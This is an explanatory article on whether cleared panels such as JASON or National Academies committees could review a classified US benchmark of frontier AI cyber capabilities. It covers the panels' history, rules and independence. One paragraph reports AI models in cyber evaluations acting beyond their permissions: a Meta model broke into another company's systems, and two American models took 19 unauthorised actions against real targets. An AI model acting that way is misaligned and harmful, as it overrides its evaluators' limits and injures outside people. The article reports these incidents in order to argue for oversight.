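# Cleared scientific panels such as JASON as models for expert review of frontier AI

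## What cleared scientific panels are, and why frontier AI raises the question

A cleared scientific panel is a group of outside experts who hold security clearances and advise the government on classified technical questions. The United States has used such panels since the early Cold War, mostly for weapons and intelligence. The best known is JASON, a group of academics that began in 1960 and chooses its own members. The National Academies, private institutions that work under an 1863 congressional charter, also run study committees, some of which handle classified material.

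For most of that history, the secret things under review belonged to the government, whereas most AI models belong to companies. But in June 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to set up a classified procedure for testing the most capable models, known as frontier models. The old question of whether a cleared panel should check the government's work on weapons programmes, and if so what kind of panel, now applies to AI as well.

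### How an outsider comes to judge a secret programme

American officials classify information at three levels, according to the harm they expect its release to cause. Releasing Confidential information could damage national security, releasing Secret information could damage it seriously, and releasing Top Secret information could cause "exceptionally grave damage". A security clearance is an official finding that a person may receive information up to a stated level. Investigators first look into the applicant's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, which can take months.

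Suppose the Air Force is developing a secret sensor to tell a warhead from a decoy, and wants a university physicist to judge whether it works. The Air Force is her sponsor, the agency that commissions and pays for the study. The Air Force also needs a contract vehicle, a standing contract through which agencies can order studies, because it cannot pay a panel without one.

The physicist needs both a clearance at the level of the test data and what officials call need-to-know. Even with a Top Secret clearance, she sees only the material that this task requires. She would get the sensor's flight-test results, say, but not the intelligence reports on how a foreign state builds its decoys, unless someone agrees that she needs them. That decision matters because she could not tell from the flight-test results alone whether the decoys in the tests looked like the real ones. The person who makes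 the decision quite possibly works for her sponsor.

A cleared reviewer might write a public report with a classified annex that holds the details. Before the public part is released, officials check it for classified information in a security review. Federal rules forbid them to classify something merely to hide a mistake or spare an agency embarrassment, but a reader without a clearance cannot tell whether they followed the rules.

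### Four kinds of adviser

The physicist could do this work as a member of several kinds of bodies, which differ mainly in who picks the members and who owns the report.

| Adviser | Who picks the members | Who owns the report |
|---|---|---|
| JASON | The existing members | The sponsor |
| Agency boards, such as the Defense Science Board | The head of the agency | The agency |
| National Academies committees | The Academies | The Academies, subject to security review |
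| Government staff | The agency that employs them | The agency |

A sponsor that picks the members can choose people who already agree with it, and one that owns the report can decide not to release it. For every adviser in the table, the government decides what is secret, so even the Academies cannot publish whatever they like.

The Defense Science Board dates from 1956. The secretary of defense appointed up to 45 members for terms of one to four years, and the board reported to the secretary. In 2026 the Pentagon merged it with the Defense Innovation Board to form the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board. An agency can choose who sits on its own board and reorganise the board whenever it likes.

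The President appoints the members of PCAST, the council that the White House describes in *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). Trump has already commissioned a report from the council on AI risks, according to a White House statement in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The statement does not connect the report with the classified testing of models.

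The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) governs most groups that federal agencies set up or use for advice. These groups must have a balanced membership, announce their meetings, open them to the public unless the subject is classified or otherwise exempt, and give the public access to their records. The act does not cover committees made up entirely of federal employees, and Congress wrote separate rules for the National Academies in 1997.

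### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Much of it concerns defending government computer networks. Section 3, the part that bears on model testing, gave a group of agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to complete two tasks.

The agencies had to build a classified benchmarking process and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, and this one measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, or roughly how well they can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, decides which models qualify. The director must first consult the national cyber director, the President's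 science adviser, the head of the civilian cyber-defence agency CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Defense Department. The Commerce Department, where the government's civilian AI testers work, is consulted on the design of the process but is not listed among those the director must consult on designations.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a company can ask the government whether a model in development counts as covered. The company can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners, who get early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be some time before the public launch, although press accounts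 tend to describe the period as the run-up to public release.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so companies' participation is, at least formally, voluntary.

The Congressional Research Service, which analyses policy for Congress, pointed out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a review designed this way could miss important models if major developers do not take part or if officials draw the criteria too narrowly. The time allowed could also be too short to find the risks. The order does not define "covered frontier model" or make clear which organisations should do the technical work of building the benchmark, or with what resources.

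The process may not be entirely voluntary in practice. In June the government placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market. It then worked with the company on their security before they returned, as Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). This happened before the classified benchmark was due, so it doesn't show how officials use the benchmark results. But a company that saw it happen may feel some pressure to accept an invitation to submit its next model, and an unsound test could then do it considerable harm.

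The NSA, whose director grades the models, is also among the agencies that are supposed to use them. Three days after the order, Trump signed a companion memorandum, NSPM-11, which, according to the Congressional Research Service, directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The NSA's interest in the models is an ordinary reason to want someone else to review the grading, though it does not show that the grading is skewed.

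### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was final. It did not release the document, disclose the testing metrics or say when companies would begin using the framework, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The next day OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and some smaller companies met officials in Washington to go over the text. Forlini described the text as a draft, could not establish whether it was final, and reported that the White House had no plans to publish it.

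People who knew about the briefing have disclosed some of its contents. According to accounts Nolan (2026) collected in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, the framework covers closed models (those whose developers keep the underlying files private) that show state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national-security risk. Her source said nobody had clearly defined either condition. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear not to be covered. Officials asked companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. A mix of administration officials runs the review. Meanwhile, the models stay in high-security environments where the company's own employees have limited access.

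The document itself has stayed secret despite a lawsuit. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested it in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records, subject to certain exemptions. It sued on 1 September, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Nine days later, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still unpublished. The government released 132 pages that month, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from them beyond the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions, because almost everything else was redacted.

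The two sides then reached an agreement in September, and the administration declined all the same to produce the key documents, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal came in a letter of 30 October with an index of what the government was holding back. The news site that published Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) went through that index. It lists 30 records, 60 pages in all:

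- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order from May, which the government cites as the record of its legal authority;
- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages together, that identify trusted partners.

The government relied partly on the national security exemption to withhold the framework. It wrote that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security", which is close but not identical to the definition of Top Secret. The order applies the word "classified" only to the benchmarking process, so officials have extended the secrecy to the framework, which sets the terms on which companies take part. The company representatives who reviewed the text in August presumably either held clearances or saw a version without the classified parts. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on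 whether the exemptions hold.

### The halt to public test reports

The public used to have another official source of measurements. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, published reports on what some of them could do. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relays this from another outlet, which cited several people familiar with the matter. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

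CAISI has since changed its name. A White House *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that Trump had signed an order on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The website of CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, now lists it as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In November ABC News reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials also said that the administration had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

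"Stopped publishing" is probably too strong. NIST is inviting public comment until 22 February 2027 on a CAISSI draft about how to measure "uplift", the extra ability that an AI system gives the person using it. Its website also has an item, possibly a published assessment, on GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. The halt may apply only to reports on leading American models, and not to guidance documents or reports on Chinese models, but that is a guess. Either way, outsiders would have trouble finding an open government measurement of the same American models to compare with the classified results.

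### Who could check a secret test?

A test of this kind can mislead without anyone intending it. The tasks may not represent real attacks well, or the testers may get less out of a model than a determined attacker would. Officials may set the wrong threshold. A company may alter a model between the test and the launch, which would explain why officials want to test versions that are nearly ready. Other researchers cannot rerun the tasks in a classified benchmark and argue about the scores, as they can with a public one.

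Mistakes in cyber testing are not rare, either. In August 2026 Nolan described an evaluation in which a Meta model, Muse Spark 1.1, gained unintended internet access because an outside testing company had misconfigured the environment. The model then broke into another company's systems. The UK government's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions by two American models against real people and organisations during its own cyber evaluations. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access but had not expected them to act against real targets. Outsiders know about both cases because Meta and the institute disclosed them. Nothing in the order, or in what is known of the framework, requires the American agencies to disclose a comparable error in a classified test.

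A self-governing panel like JASON, whose members choose one another, could judge from outside the testing agencies whether a secret test is sound. The government could instead commission a National Academies committee to do this. Rather than use cleared panels, some people would rely on arrangements such as stronger testers inside government or embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors that an AI company gives access to its internal systems under contract.

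## The case for a self-governing panel: how JASON works

When scientists publish openly, outsiders check their work. A rival laboratory may repeat the experiment and get a different result, or a reader may find a mistake in the mathematics. These people don't depend on the project for their salaries, and some would be pleased to prove it wrong. Secrecy excludes nearly all of them, because the people most likely to have both a clearance and a need-to-know already work on the programme.

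JASON's members think they are most useful when reviewing classified science. *JASON past, present, and future* (Finkbeiner, 2011) reports their argument that nobody can send this work out for ordinary peer review, and that the small, isolated communities of government scientists who do it may lose touch with reality. Ann Finkbeiner, a science writer, had interviewed 36 members for her 2006 history of the group, *The Jasons*. That was "roughly half of the membership", according to *The Secret History of the JASONs* (Aftergood, 2006).

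The case for outside review holds even if government scientists are honest and capable. A team that has spent five years on a sensor may share an assumption that nobody remembers making, and its managers may not know enough physics to question it. An agency's own advisers may also be too kind. JASON's sponsors gave Finkbeiner a hypothetical case: a technology isn't working, and the agency's director asks its science board for help. The board doesn't want to kill the project, so it recommends more research. The director suspects that the board is being polite and turns to JASON, a step one sponsor compared to throwing raw meat to a lion.

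Peter Zimmerman, a senior arms-control official at the State Department, paid JASON $20,000 to review the "hafnium bomb", a proposed weapon the size of a hand grenade that its backers said would have the power of a small atomic bomb. The reviewers found fatal flaws in the idea, and Congress later ended the programme. Zimmerman thought this had saved at least tens of millions of dollars, according to *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, a 2019 article by POGO, a group that monitors government waste.

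Most of the people who make this case belong to JASON or have hired it. The members believe they have saved the government billions of dollars on technologies that don't work, but this is speculation, because Finkbeiner found that JASON doesn't formally track what happens after its studies. Steven Aftergood, who follows government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), has less of a stake in the group. In a 2019 WAMC radio story, *After Pentagon Ends Contract, Top-Secret Scientists Group Vows To Carry On*, he praised the Jasons, as members are known, for offering "the opposite of cheerleading".

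The argument also has a gap, because a manager who would rather not know the answer can avoid asking JASON. Sponsors told Finkbeiner that they don't ask unless they really want the answer. Congress has occasionally dealt with this in the nuclear weapons programme by refusing to renew a project's funding until JASON has reviewed it.

In classified AI testing, the case for a panel is stronger for the benchmark and its threshold than for the models. Outsiders can't check the benchmark or the threshold. The models are less isolated than a secret sensor, because the companies' own staff know them well and anyone can probe a model once it is on sale.

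### How the group began

In 1958, a year after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, the physicists John Wheeler and Eugene Wigner and the economist Oskar Morgenstern organised Project 137, a summer programme that introduced academic scientists to military problems. Wheeler then tried to create a full-time organisation for military research. Few of his colleagues were keen, according to *The Jasons* (Panofsky, 2006), a review of Finkbeiner's book by a physicist who had been a Jason since 1965.

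Three of the younger physicists, Marvin Goldberger, Kenneth Watson and Keith Brueckner, proposed work that professors could do without giving up their university posts. The physicist Charles Townes arranged a place for the group at his employer, the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that worked for the Pentagon. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, later renamed DARPA, funded the group. The founders agreed on the plan in December 1959, and about 20 physicists, mostly theorists, began work in January 1960. Goldberger's wife, Mildred, disliked the Pentagon's name for the group, Project Sunrise, and suggested JASON, after the hero of the Greek myth.

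David Katcher, JASON's first executive secretary, recalled that Townes wanted administrators to fit the administration around the scientists' work rather than their own convenience (Aaserud 1986, *Interview of David Katcher*). Katcher thought his physics degree had helped him protect the members from bureaucrats who didn't understand how scientists worked.

The arrangement has survived two changes of host. According to an archival record, SNAC's *JASON Defense Advisory Group*, the Institute for Defense Analyses ran the group until 1972, the Stanford Research Institute ran it from 1973 to 1982, and the MITRE Corporation, another nonprofit that works for the government, took over in 1983. The host handles travel, money and security, while a steering committee of JASON members decides who joins.

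### One study, from question to report

Suppose the Air Force takes its secret warhead sensor to JASON instead of to a single physicist, and asks whether the sensor is any good. JASON would not accept the question in that form. It wants questions that are well defined, specific, answerable and useful, and its members call the alternative "standing around admiring the problem".

The two sides might settle on a narrower question, such as whether the sensor can tell a warhead from three known types of decoy within 20 seconds, given the noise in the flight-test data. A physicist can answer that with a calculation. But the question leaves out any decoy that isn't on a list the Air Force helped to draw up. An independent panel can therefore correctly answer a question that misses the main danger. The equivalent in an AI review would be asking whether the testers scored the benchmark correctly,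 but not whether its tasks resemble real attacks.

MITRE then prepares a proposal for the study, and the Air Force funds the work by placing an order under the standing contract. Section 222 of the defence act for fiscal 2020, set out in U.S. Congress' *Advisory Role of JASON Scientific Advisory Group* (2019), requires an agency that orders a study to cover its full cost, including a share of the overhead. The contract that began in 2021 provided for both "standard" and "letter" studies, the latter presumably shorter, according to HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010*, a commercial database record.

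In the spring, the engineers who built the sensor brief the members and hand over their data. In JASON's early years, the members heard a series of secret briefings in Washington and then decided for themselves what to study. Today the work starts with a sponsor's question. This makes it more likely that somebody will use the answer, but less likely that the Jasons will look into a problem nobody has asked about.

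JASON does its main work over six weeks in the summer in La Jolla, California. Members meet at General Atomics, a defence contractor, in what they describe as grubby little offices. The host organisation has to maintain a SCIF, a secure facility for handling the most sensitive intelligence. It also manages clearances up to Top Secret with access to such intelligence, and to "special access" programmes, which have even tighter rules, according to Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026).

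A few members with relevant knowledge would take on the sensor study, perhaps with others who have never worked on missile defence. They would work from basic physics rather than take the engineers' conclusions on trust. They would ask how much infrared light a warhead gives off, how much of it reaches the sensor, and how different a decoy would have to look. JASON also does experiments occasionally, although it wouldn't give Finkbeiner any examples.

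Other Jasons criticise the draft before JASON submits it. This is the group's substitute for peer review, and it depends on colleagues being willing to be rude to each other. Members told Finkbeiner that much of JASON's value comes from long arguments in person, so they dislike it when someone comes for only part of the summer. The finished report is due by 1 October and goes to the Air Force, which owns it.

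JASON's reviews can identify specifically where an idea fails. The group once reviewed an army programme to develop a rail gun, which uses an electric current to fire a projectile along two metal rails. The members agreed that such a gun could shoot farther and faster than conventional artillery, but concluded that making it small enough to fit on a tank would require too many unlikely breakthroughs. The Pentagon's research office ended the programme on their advice.

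A JASON study ordinarily takes about half a year from the spring briefing to the report. That timetable would suit a review of the AI benchmark much better than a review of each model within the 30-day access period.

### Who the members are

It's hard to say how many Jasons there are because the group doesn't publish a list of members. Only the chair and vice-chair identified themselves as members when POGO wrote about the group in 2019. The Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, gave a figure for 2002, when DARPA had just cut its ties with the group. The latest figure comes from a Pentagon notice of May 2026, summarised in HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*.

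| Year | Members | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | about 20 | Finkbeiner |
| 2002 | 50 | Nautilus Institute |
| 2006 | about 70, if 36 was roughly half | Aftergood |
| 2011 | 30 to 40 | Finkbeiner |
| 2019 | about 40 | POGO |
| 2019 | about 60 | WAMC |
| 2026 | about 70 | HigherGov |

The group probably didn't shrink by half between 2006 and 2011 and then double again. Members can stay on as senior advisers, and the lower figures may count only those active in a given summer.

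JASON takes in two to five new members a year. At that rate, a group of 70 would need 14 to 35 years to replace everyone. Members can stay as long as they like unless management asks them to leave. The biochemist Gerald Joyce had been a member for 14 years when he was about to become chair in 2011, and he still had not reached the median length of service. He said it took that long to "know who's on the chess board and how things are done".

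Long service is useful on a subject like the nuclear stockpile, where JASON's members may know the history of a problem better than the official who commissions the study. The advantage is less clear in AI. A two-year-old cyber benchmark may be of little use for today's models, and a panel that renewed its membership as slowly as JASON could find that most of its members had learned the subject when the technology was very different. New and old members could both learn quickly, but someone setting up an AI panel shouldn't assume that recruiting as JASON does would keep it up to date.

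JASON paid its members $850 a day in 2004, or $25,500 for six five-day weeks. Finkbeiner wrote that they could have made ten times as much by consulting for industry. She found that they came because they cared about national security and enjoyed working together on topics new to all of them, which some compared to being back in graduate school. Members gave up a large part of every summer, which took time away from their research and their families. Some came for only four days a week, or skipped a year. When members discuss how hard it is to keep people coming, they talk about the group's "sticking coefficient", a term from surface physics.

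In 2011, between half and three-quarters of JASON's studies were classified. In 2019 the group was producing 12 to 15 reports a year for about $7 million in total, or roughly half a million dollars each. That is very little by the Pentagon's standards, and Russell Hemley, then its chair, called the group a bargain.

JASON is apparently still at work. In March 2026 the Pentagon gave MITRE an order worth up to $7.0 million to run the group until February 2027, according to HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010-HQ003426FE078*. The order falls under a standing contract that was due to expire on 27 August. In May the Pentagon began looking for an organisation to take on the work afterwards, and it intended to consider only university-affiliated and federally funded research centres because it wanted unbiased research. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has signed a new contract.

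In 1960, JASON's members were almost all physicists. DARPA broadened its own work into materials and computing in the early 1970s, and JASON, "after some acrimony", began to add people from other fields. The first woman, the astronomer Claire Max, joined in 1983. By the end of the 1980s the members included computer scientists, mathematicians, engineers and oceanographers.

Biologists joined JASON in the 1990s, when the government wanted advice on biological weapons. The group had to hold training sessions so that the biologists and physicists could understand each other, and some of the physicists learned to sequence DNA. By 2011 only half the members were physicists, although just 10 per cent were women. In 2017 JASON knew enough about computing to write a report on AI for the Pentagon.

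A self-selecting group can change its expertise, but JASON took decades to do so and changed after its customers had. In 2011, Joyce planned a more deliberate method. He would list keywords for each member's expertise and ask the regular sponsors which ones they needed most. This would give sponsors some influence over the kind of scientist who joins, but not over which individual is chosen.

### What protects its independence

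Most Jasons live on a university salary. If a sponsor dislikes a report and never hires them again, they lose some summer income and some interesting company, but not their jobs. A government scientist or a contractor's engineer may have much more to lose.

University salaries don't remove every conflict of interest. Some members worked in private industry in 2019, according to the WAMC story, and a professor may run a laboratory on grants from the department whose programme she is reviewing. Universities can have conflicts too. More than 20 per cent of Caltech's budget came from the Defense Department in 1964, according to a historical essay excerpted in Isegoria's *The group was elitist, but it was also meritocratic* (2023). On an AI panel, conflicts would more likely involve money from AI companies. A professor who consults for one of them might be independent of the NSA and still have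 a stake in how the agency grades a model.

JASON also tries not to depend on a single sponsor. If one takes offence, another may still have work for it. In 2011 it took questions from five to ten sponsors. About 60 per cent of the questions came from the Energy Department, the Pentagon's research office and the intelligence agencies, and the rest from a changing group that included the Department of Homeland Security.

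This protection is weaker than it looks, because the sponsors have generally paid through the same contract. When DARPA broke with JASON in 2002, it was supplying nearly half the budget and passing along the rest from other sponsors. After the Pentagon ended its contract in 2019, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, gave JASON a new one. But other agencies couldn't order studies through the new contract as they had through the Pentagon's, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 23 No. 23*. An AI panel that worked only for the NSA would have even less protection.

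The rule against policy advice is meant to keep the group out of political fights. JASON will tell a sponsor whether a weapon would work, but not whether the country should build it, so an official who disagrees with the members' politics can still use their calculations. The group also turns down social science, which sponsors have occasionally requested to help them understand insurgents and terrorists.

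The line between the two kinds of advice is not always clear. In a 1995 study, JASON concluded that the United States could judge its nuclear weapons reliable without testing them, which allowed President Clinton to sign the treaty banning nuclear tests. The finding was technical, but everyone involved must have known what it would be used for. Panofsky, who thought highly of the group, believed that most of its members were "for arms control at heart", and that military officials knew this and valued the group's objectivity anyway.

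Members' views may affect which studies they choose to do. In 1967 four Jasons wrote a secret report that argued, on military grounds, against using tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam. One of them, the physicist Steven Weinberg, later admitted that the conclusions were more or less what they had expected from the start. The report left out his ethical objections, and he would not have helped to write it if he had expected a different answer. The analysis may have been sound, but a reader who knew only that the report was technical would not have known why its authors chose to write it.

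In AI testing, the rule would let a panel say whether a benchmark separates models that can break into a well-defended network from those that can't. Officials, not the panel, would decide how much of that ability should make a model "covered", because that depends partly on how much risk the country is willing to accept. The panel could still work out the consequences of a proposed threshold, such as how many dangerous models would fall below it.

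Defenders most value the rule that no sponsor may nominate a member. FAS's *JASON Abides* (2020) argued that sponsors cannot skew JASON's studies by appointing political allies or unqualified people, as the first Trump administration had recently done with the Defense Business Board. Finkbeiner argued that a government needs an adviser "independent enough to divorce you" if it wants honest advice.

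Events since then have strengthened this argument. *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (Riddle, 2026) reports that since President Trump took office, the federal government has dismissed hundreds of the leading experts it recruited as volunteer advisers. *DOE Science Committee Draws Concerns Over Limited Expertise* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Energy Department now has a smaller scientific advisory committee, and that scientists doubt the committee has the expertise to plan the future of the physical sciences. An official who can't choose a panel's members also can't dismiss them one by one, but can still withhold data from the whole panel or stop paying it.

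### Who holds the Jasons to account?

A group that picks its own members, meets in secret and doesn't publish their names is easy to criticize. According to the essay on Isegoria, the first Jasons were all friends of the founders. The members might choose people who think as they do, overlook a colleague's conflict of interest or keep a prominent scientist too long after their work has declined, and the public would have no way to find out.

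This objection dates back to the Vietnam War, when Jasons helped design an "electronic barrier" of sensors to detect North Vietnamese troops moving south. After their role became public, protesters confronted them on their campuses. Parallel Narratives' *Science Against the People*, a pamphlet by the group's critics, reports that about sixty scientists, mostly Europeans, signed a statement condemning colleagues who had taken part in the war, citing the Jasons specifically. Panofsky replied that the Jasons had meant the barrier to reduce the violence, as an alternative to a bombing campaign they had found ineffective. The Air Force diverted the sensors to support more bombing. Critics could denounce the members, but they couldn't remove them or read most of their work.

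Defenders reply that JASON has to satisfy its customers. Joyce called it "a collective independent contractor", whose budget is the sum of the studies it is doing. Sponsors will go elsewhere if the work is poor. In 2011 the group had more requests than it could accept. Congress can also monitor it, because the fiscal 2020 act told the secretary of defense to send the congressional defence committees an annual summary of JASON's studies and spending. As for the members' influence on one another, defenders would rather have scientists judge scientists than leave the job to the officials whose programmes are under review.

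## The case for commissioned study committees: the National Academies' classified work

Someone who distrusts JASON because its members choose one another in private might prefer the National Academies. The Academies appoint a new committee for each study and publish its members' names. Federal law requires the Academies to give the public at least a shortened version of the final report, whereas a JASON report belongs to its sponsor.

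The case for giving secret work to such a committee is that people who can't see the evidence can still find out who saw it, what question the committee had to answer and who paid. The sponsor doesn't choose the members. The Academies can also pick people to suit a single question, while JASON has to rely on its current members. A committee on the AI benchmark could include someone who tests company networks by breaking into them, without requiring that person to stay for 14 years.

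These protections depend on openness, but the agency that pays for a classified study may also decide how much of it is secret.

### The rules, and what secrecy does to them

Suppose Congress orders a study of whether the classified AI benchmark really measures a model's ability to attack a well-defended network, and tells an agency to pay for it. The Academies' staff and board members would first work with the agency on a statement of task that sets the study's questions, duration and cost. The executive committee of the Academies' governing board must approve the statement, according to a description of the process on the National Academies' website in 2016. The sponsor therefore helps to frame the question, much as it does at JASON. But the Academies can publish a statement of task even when the evidence is secret, so an outsider could notice if the statement covered how the benchmark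 is scored but not whether its tasks resemble real attacks.

The later steps rest on section 15 of FACA, which Congress added in December 1997. In fiscal 1997, the National Academy of Sciences got about 85 per cent of its funding, or $145 million, from the federal government, according to *Federal Research* (1998), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. Academy officials told GAO that they wanted sole authority to appoint committees and freedom from their sponsors' influence. They also feared that open deliberations would stifle debate and deter potential members, and that FACA's ordinary paperwork requirements would make the Academy too slow to be useful. Congress gave them most of what they wanted, but the change did little to reduce the Academy's dependence on federal funding.

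Congress's 1997 amendments to the *Federal Advisory Committee Act* bar an agency from using a committee's advice if any federal agency actually managed or controlled the committee. The Academy must publish the members' names and short biographies and let the public comment. The comment period is now 20 calendar days, during which appointments are provisional, according to the National Academies' *Provide Comments on a Project*. The law lets the Academy close meetings and withhold documents that would reveal classified information, but it has no such exception for the names. An AI company could look up who was about to judge the test of its models and object to a rival's consultant, and a foreign intelligence service could read the same list.

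The Academy must also make its "best efforts" to keep out anyone with a relevant conflict of interest. If it decides that a conflict is unavoidable, it can appoint the person but must promptly disclose the conflict. The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, COI, and Independence* (2025) covers financial interests that the committee's work could directly affect, including those of a member's spouse or dependent children. Secret work makes unavoidable conflicts more likely, because most of the people who know a secret programme well have worked on it. In AI, many of the people who know the frontier models best work for the companies that make them.

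These checks can fail even when nothing is classified. POGO (2021) described a 14-member committee on which two people had disclosed conflicts and another seven had undisclosed ties. A tie in POGO's sense isn't necessarily a conflict under the Academies' policy, and a critic can count ties generously. But POGO could count them only because the Academies had published the members' names, and outsiders couldn't make the same count for JASON.

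Sessions in which outsiders give a committee information must ordinarily be open to the public, unless they would reveal material that an agency could withhold under the Freedom of Information Act. That material includes trade secrets as well as classified information, so a committee could meet privately with an AI company or the NSA. Committee members deliberate in private regardless, and the public gets a brief summary. In a classified study, the public may see almost nothing of how the committee gathered its evidence.

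Outside experts then criticise the draft. The committee doesn't know who they are, and neither the sponsor nor the public may have the report until the review is finished, according to the National Academies' *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work*. The Academy must name the principal reviewers after publication, again with no exception for secret studies. This is a stronger check than JASON's, which relies on members criticising one another. But reviewers of a classified draft need clearances too, so the Academies must find a second group of cleared experts.

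Finally, the Academy must publish the report or, if the full text would reveal protected material, an abbreviated version. Section 15 leaves that judgement to the Academy, but the Academy can't overrule an agency that has classified the text. The section also sets no deadline for the government's security review.

### Cryptography: 13 cleared members out of 16

In the early 1990s the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the government obtain the key. Critics of such policies often heard the reply "if you knew what we knew, you would agree with us". In November 1993 Congress asked the Academies to study cryptography policy and required the NSA to cooperate fully.

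The committee had 16 members. They included Ann Caracristi, who had retired from the NSA, and Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor and one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, as well as lawyers and technology executives. Thirteen were fully cleared and received classified briefings. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes how the committee tried to act as a "surrogate" for well-meaning people who feared what secrecy might be hiding, by asking the questions they would have asked. (The Council was the Academies' operating arm, and published all four of the reports discussed here.)

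The 13 agreed that the secrets were important to an official deciding what to do in a particular case the next day, but not very relevant to the broad direction of policy. For example, intelligence officials had told them what various countries were doing. An official needs to know which countries those are, but the committee's argument needed only the fact that some countries would always be friendly and others unfriendly. The committee therefore wrote a single unclassified report with no classified annex. Members without full clearance could sign every sentence based on evidence they had seen, although they had to take their colleagues' word that nothing in the briefings undercut it.

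The committee favoured wider use of encryption and looser export controls, and called for a public debate. If a group with no cleared members had recommended the same things, officials could have answered that it hadn't seen the secret evidence. The committee argued that no agency could plausibly say this to a group that had heard the briefings.

That claim depends on whether the agencies told the members everything relevant. The committee admitted that it could not distinguish withheld information from information that didn't exist. It gave two main reasons to think the agencies had cooperated. Several members had long classified experience with these agencies and heard nothing inconsistent with it, and the agencies had every motive to make the best case for their positions. The second reason is weak, because an agency making its best case has no motive to volunteer the evidence against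 it. The first is better, but it means the committee's independence depended partly on having former insiders as members.

The contract funding the study wasn't signed until 30 September 1994, more than ten months after Congress had asked for the study. The last clearance came through about five months after the committee's first meeting. The committee finished 18 months after that meeting, well within the two years Congress had allowed from the final clearance. It also drew on an unpublished JASON study of encryption and privacy from August 1993, so one kind of panel can use another's work.

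### Spent nuclear fuel: a rebuttal before the report

Spent nuclear fuel has to cool in a pool of water for about five years before it can go into a dry cask. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a group of scientists argued in a Princeton journal that terrorists could drain a pool and start a fire worse than Chernobyl. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, maintained that the pools were as safe as casks. Congress asked the Academies for a classified report within six months and an unclassified summary within 12.

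The Academies appointed 17 members, two of whom resigned early in 2004. The remaining 15 included a retired Commission official, a scientist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and Peter Zimmerman, who had hired JASON to review the hafnium bomb. Presumably all of them had clearances, since they wrote a classified report. The National Research Council's *Safety and Security of Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage* (2006) lists 15 outsiders who reviewed the draft, including Frank von Hippel, who had helped write the alarming Princeton article, and Richard Meserve, a former chairman of the Commission. Meserve also chaired the Academies board responsible for the study, but took no part in overseeing it.

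The National Research Council committee met six times between February and June 2004, mostly in closed sessions. It held open sessions at three meetings to hear from industry, independent analysts and the public. Members visited nuclear plants in Illinois, New York and Arizona, and some visited storage sites in Germany. They had time for only limited calculations of their own, so they concentrated on whether the existing security analyses were objective, complete and credible. Most of the Commission's studies were unfinished, so the committee had to rely on briefings by the people doing them.

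The members praised the cooperation they received, but according to the National Research Council report, they could not obtain some of the information they needed, even though they had a mandate from Congress and were writing a classified report on terrorist attacks. The missing information included details of the "design basis threat", the official description of the attack that a plant must be able to withstand. A committee on the AI benchmark might similarly receive the test results but not the intelligence about which attackers the tasks were supposed to represent.

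Secrecy had also damaged the work under review. Sandia National Laboratories was studying aircraft impacts for the Commission while EPRI, an industry research institute, studied them for the power companies. The National Research Council committee found that EPRI couldn't see Sandia's physical test results, which would have helped it check its models. When EPRI finished, the Commission designated EPRI's results as safeguards information, a protected category, and some EPRI analysts lost access to their own work.

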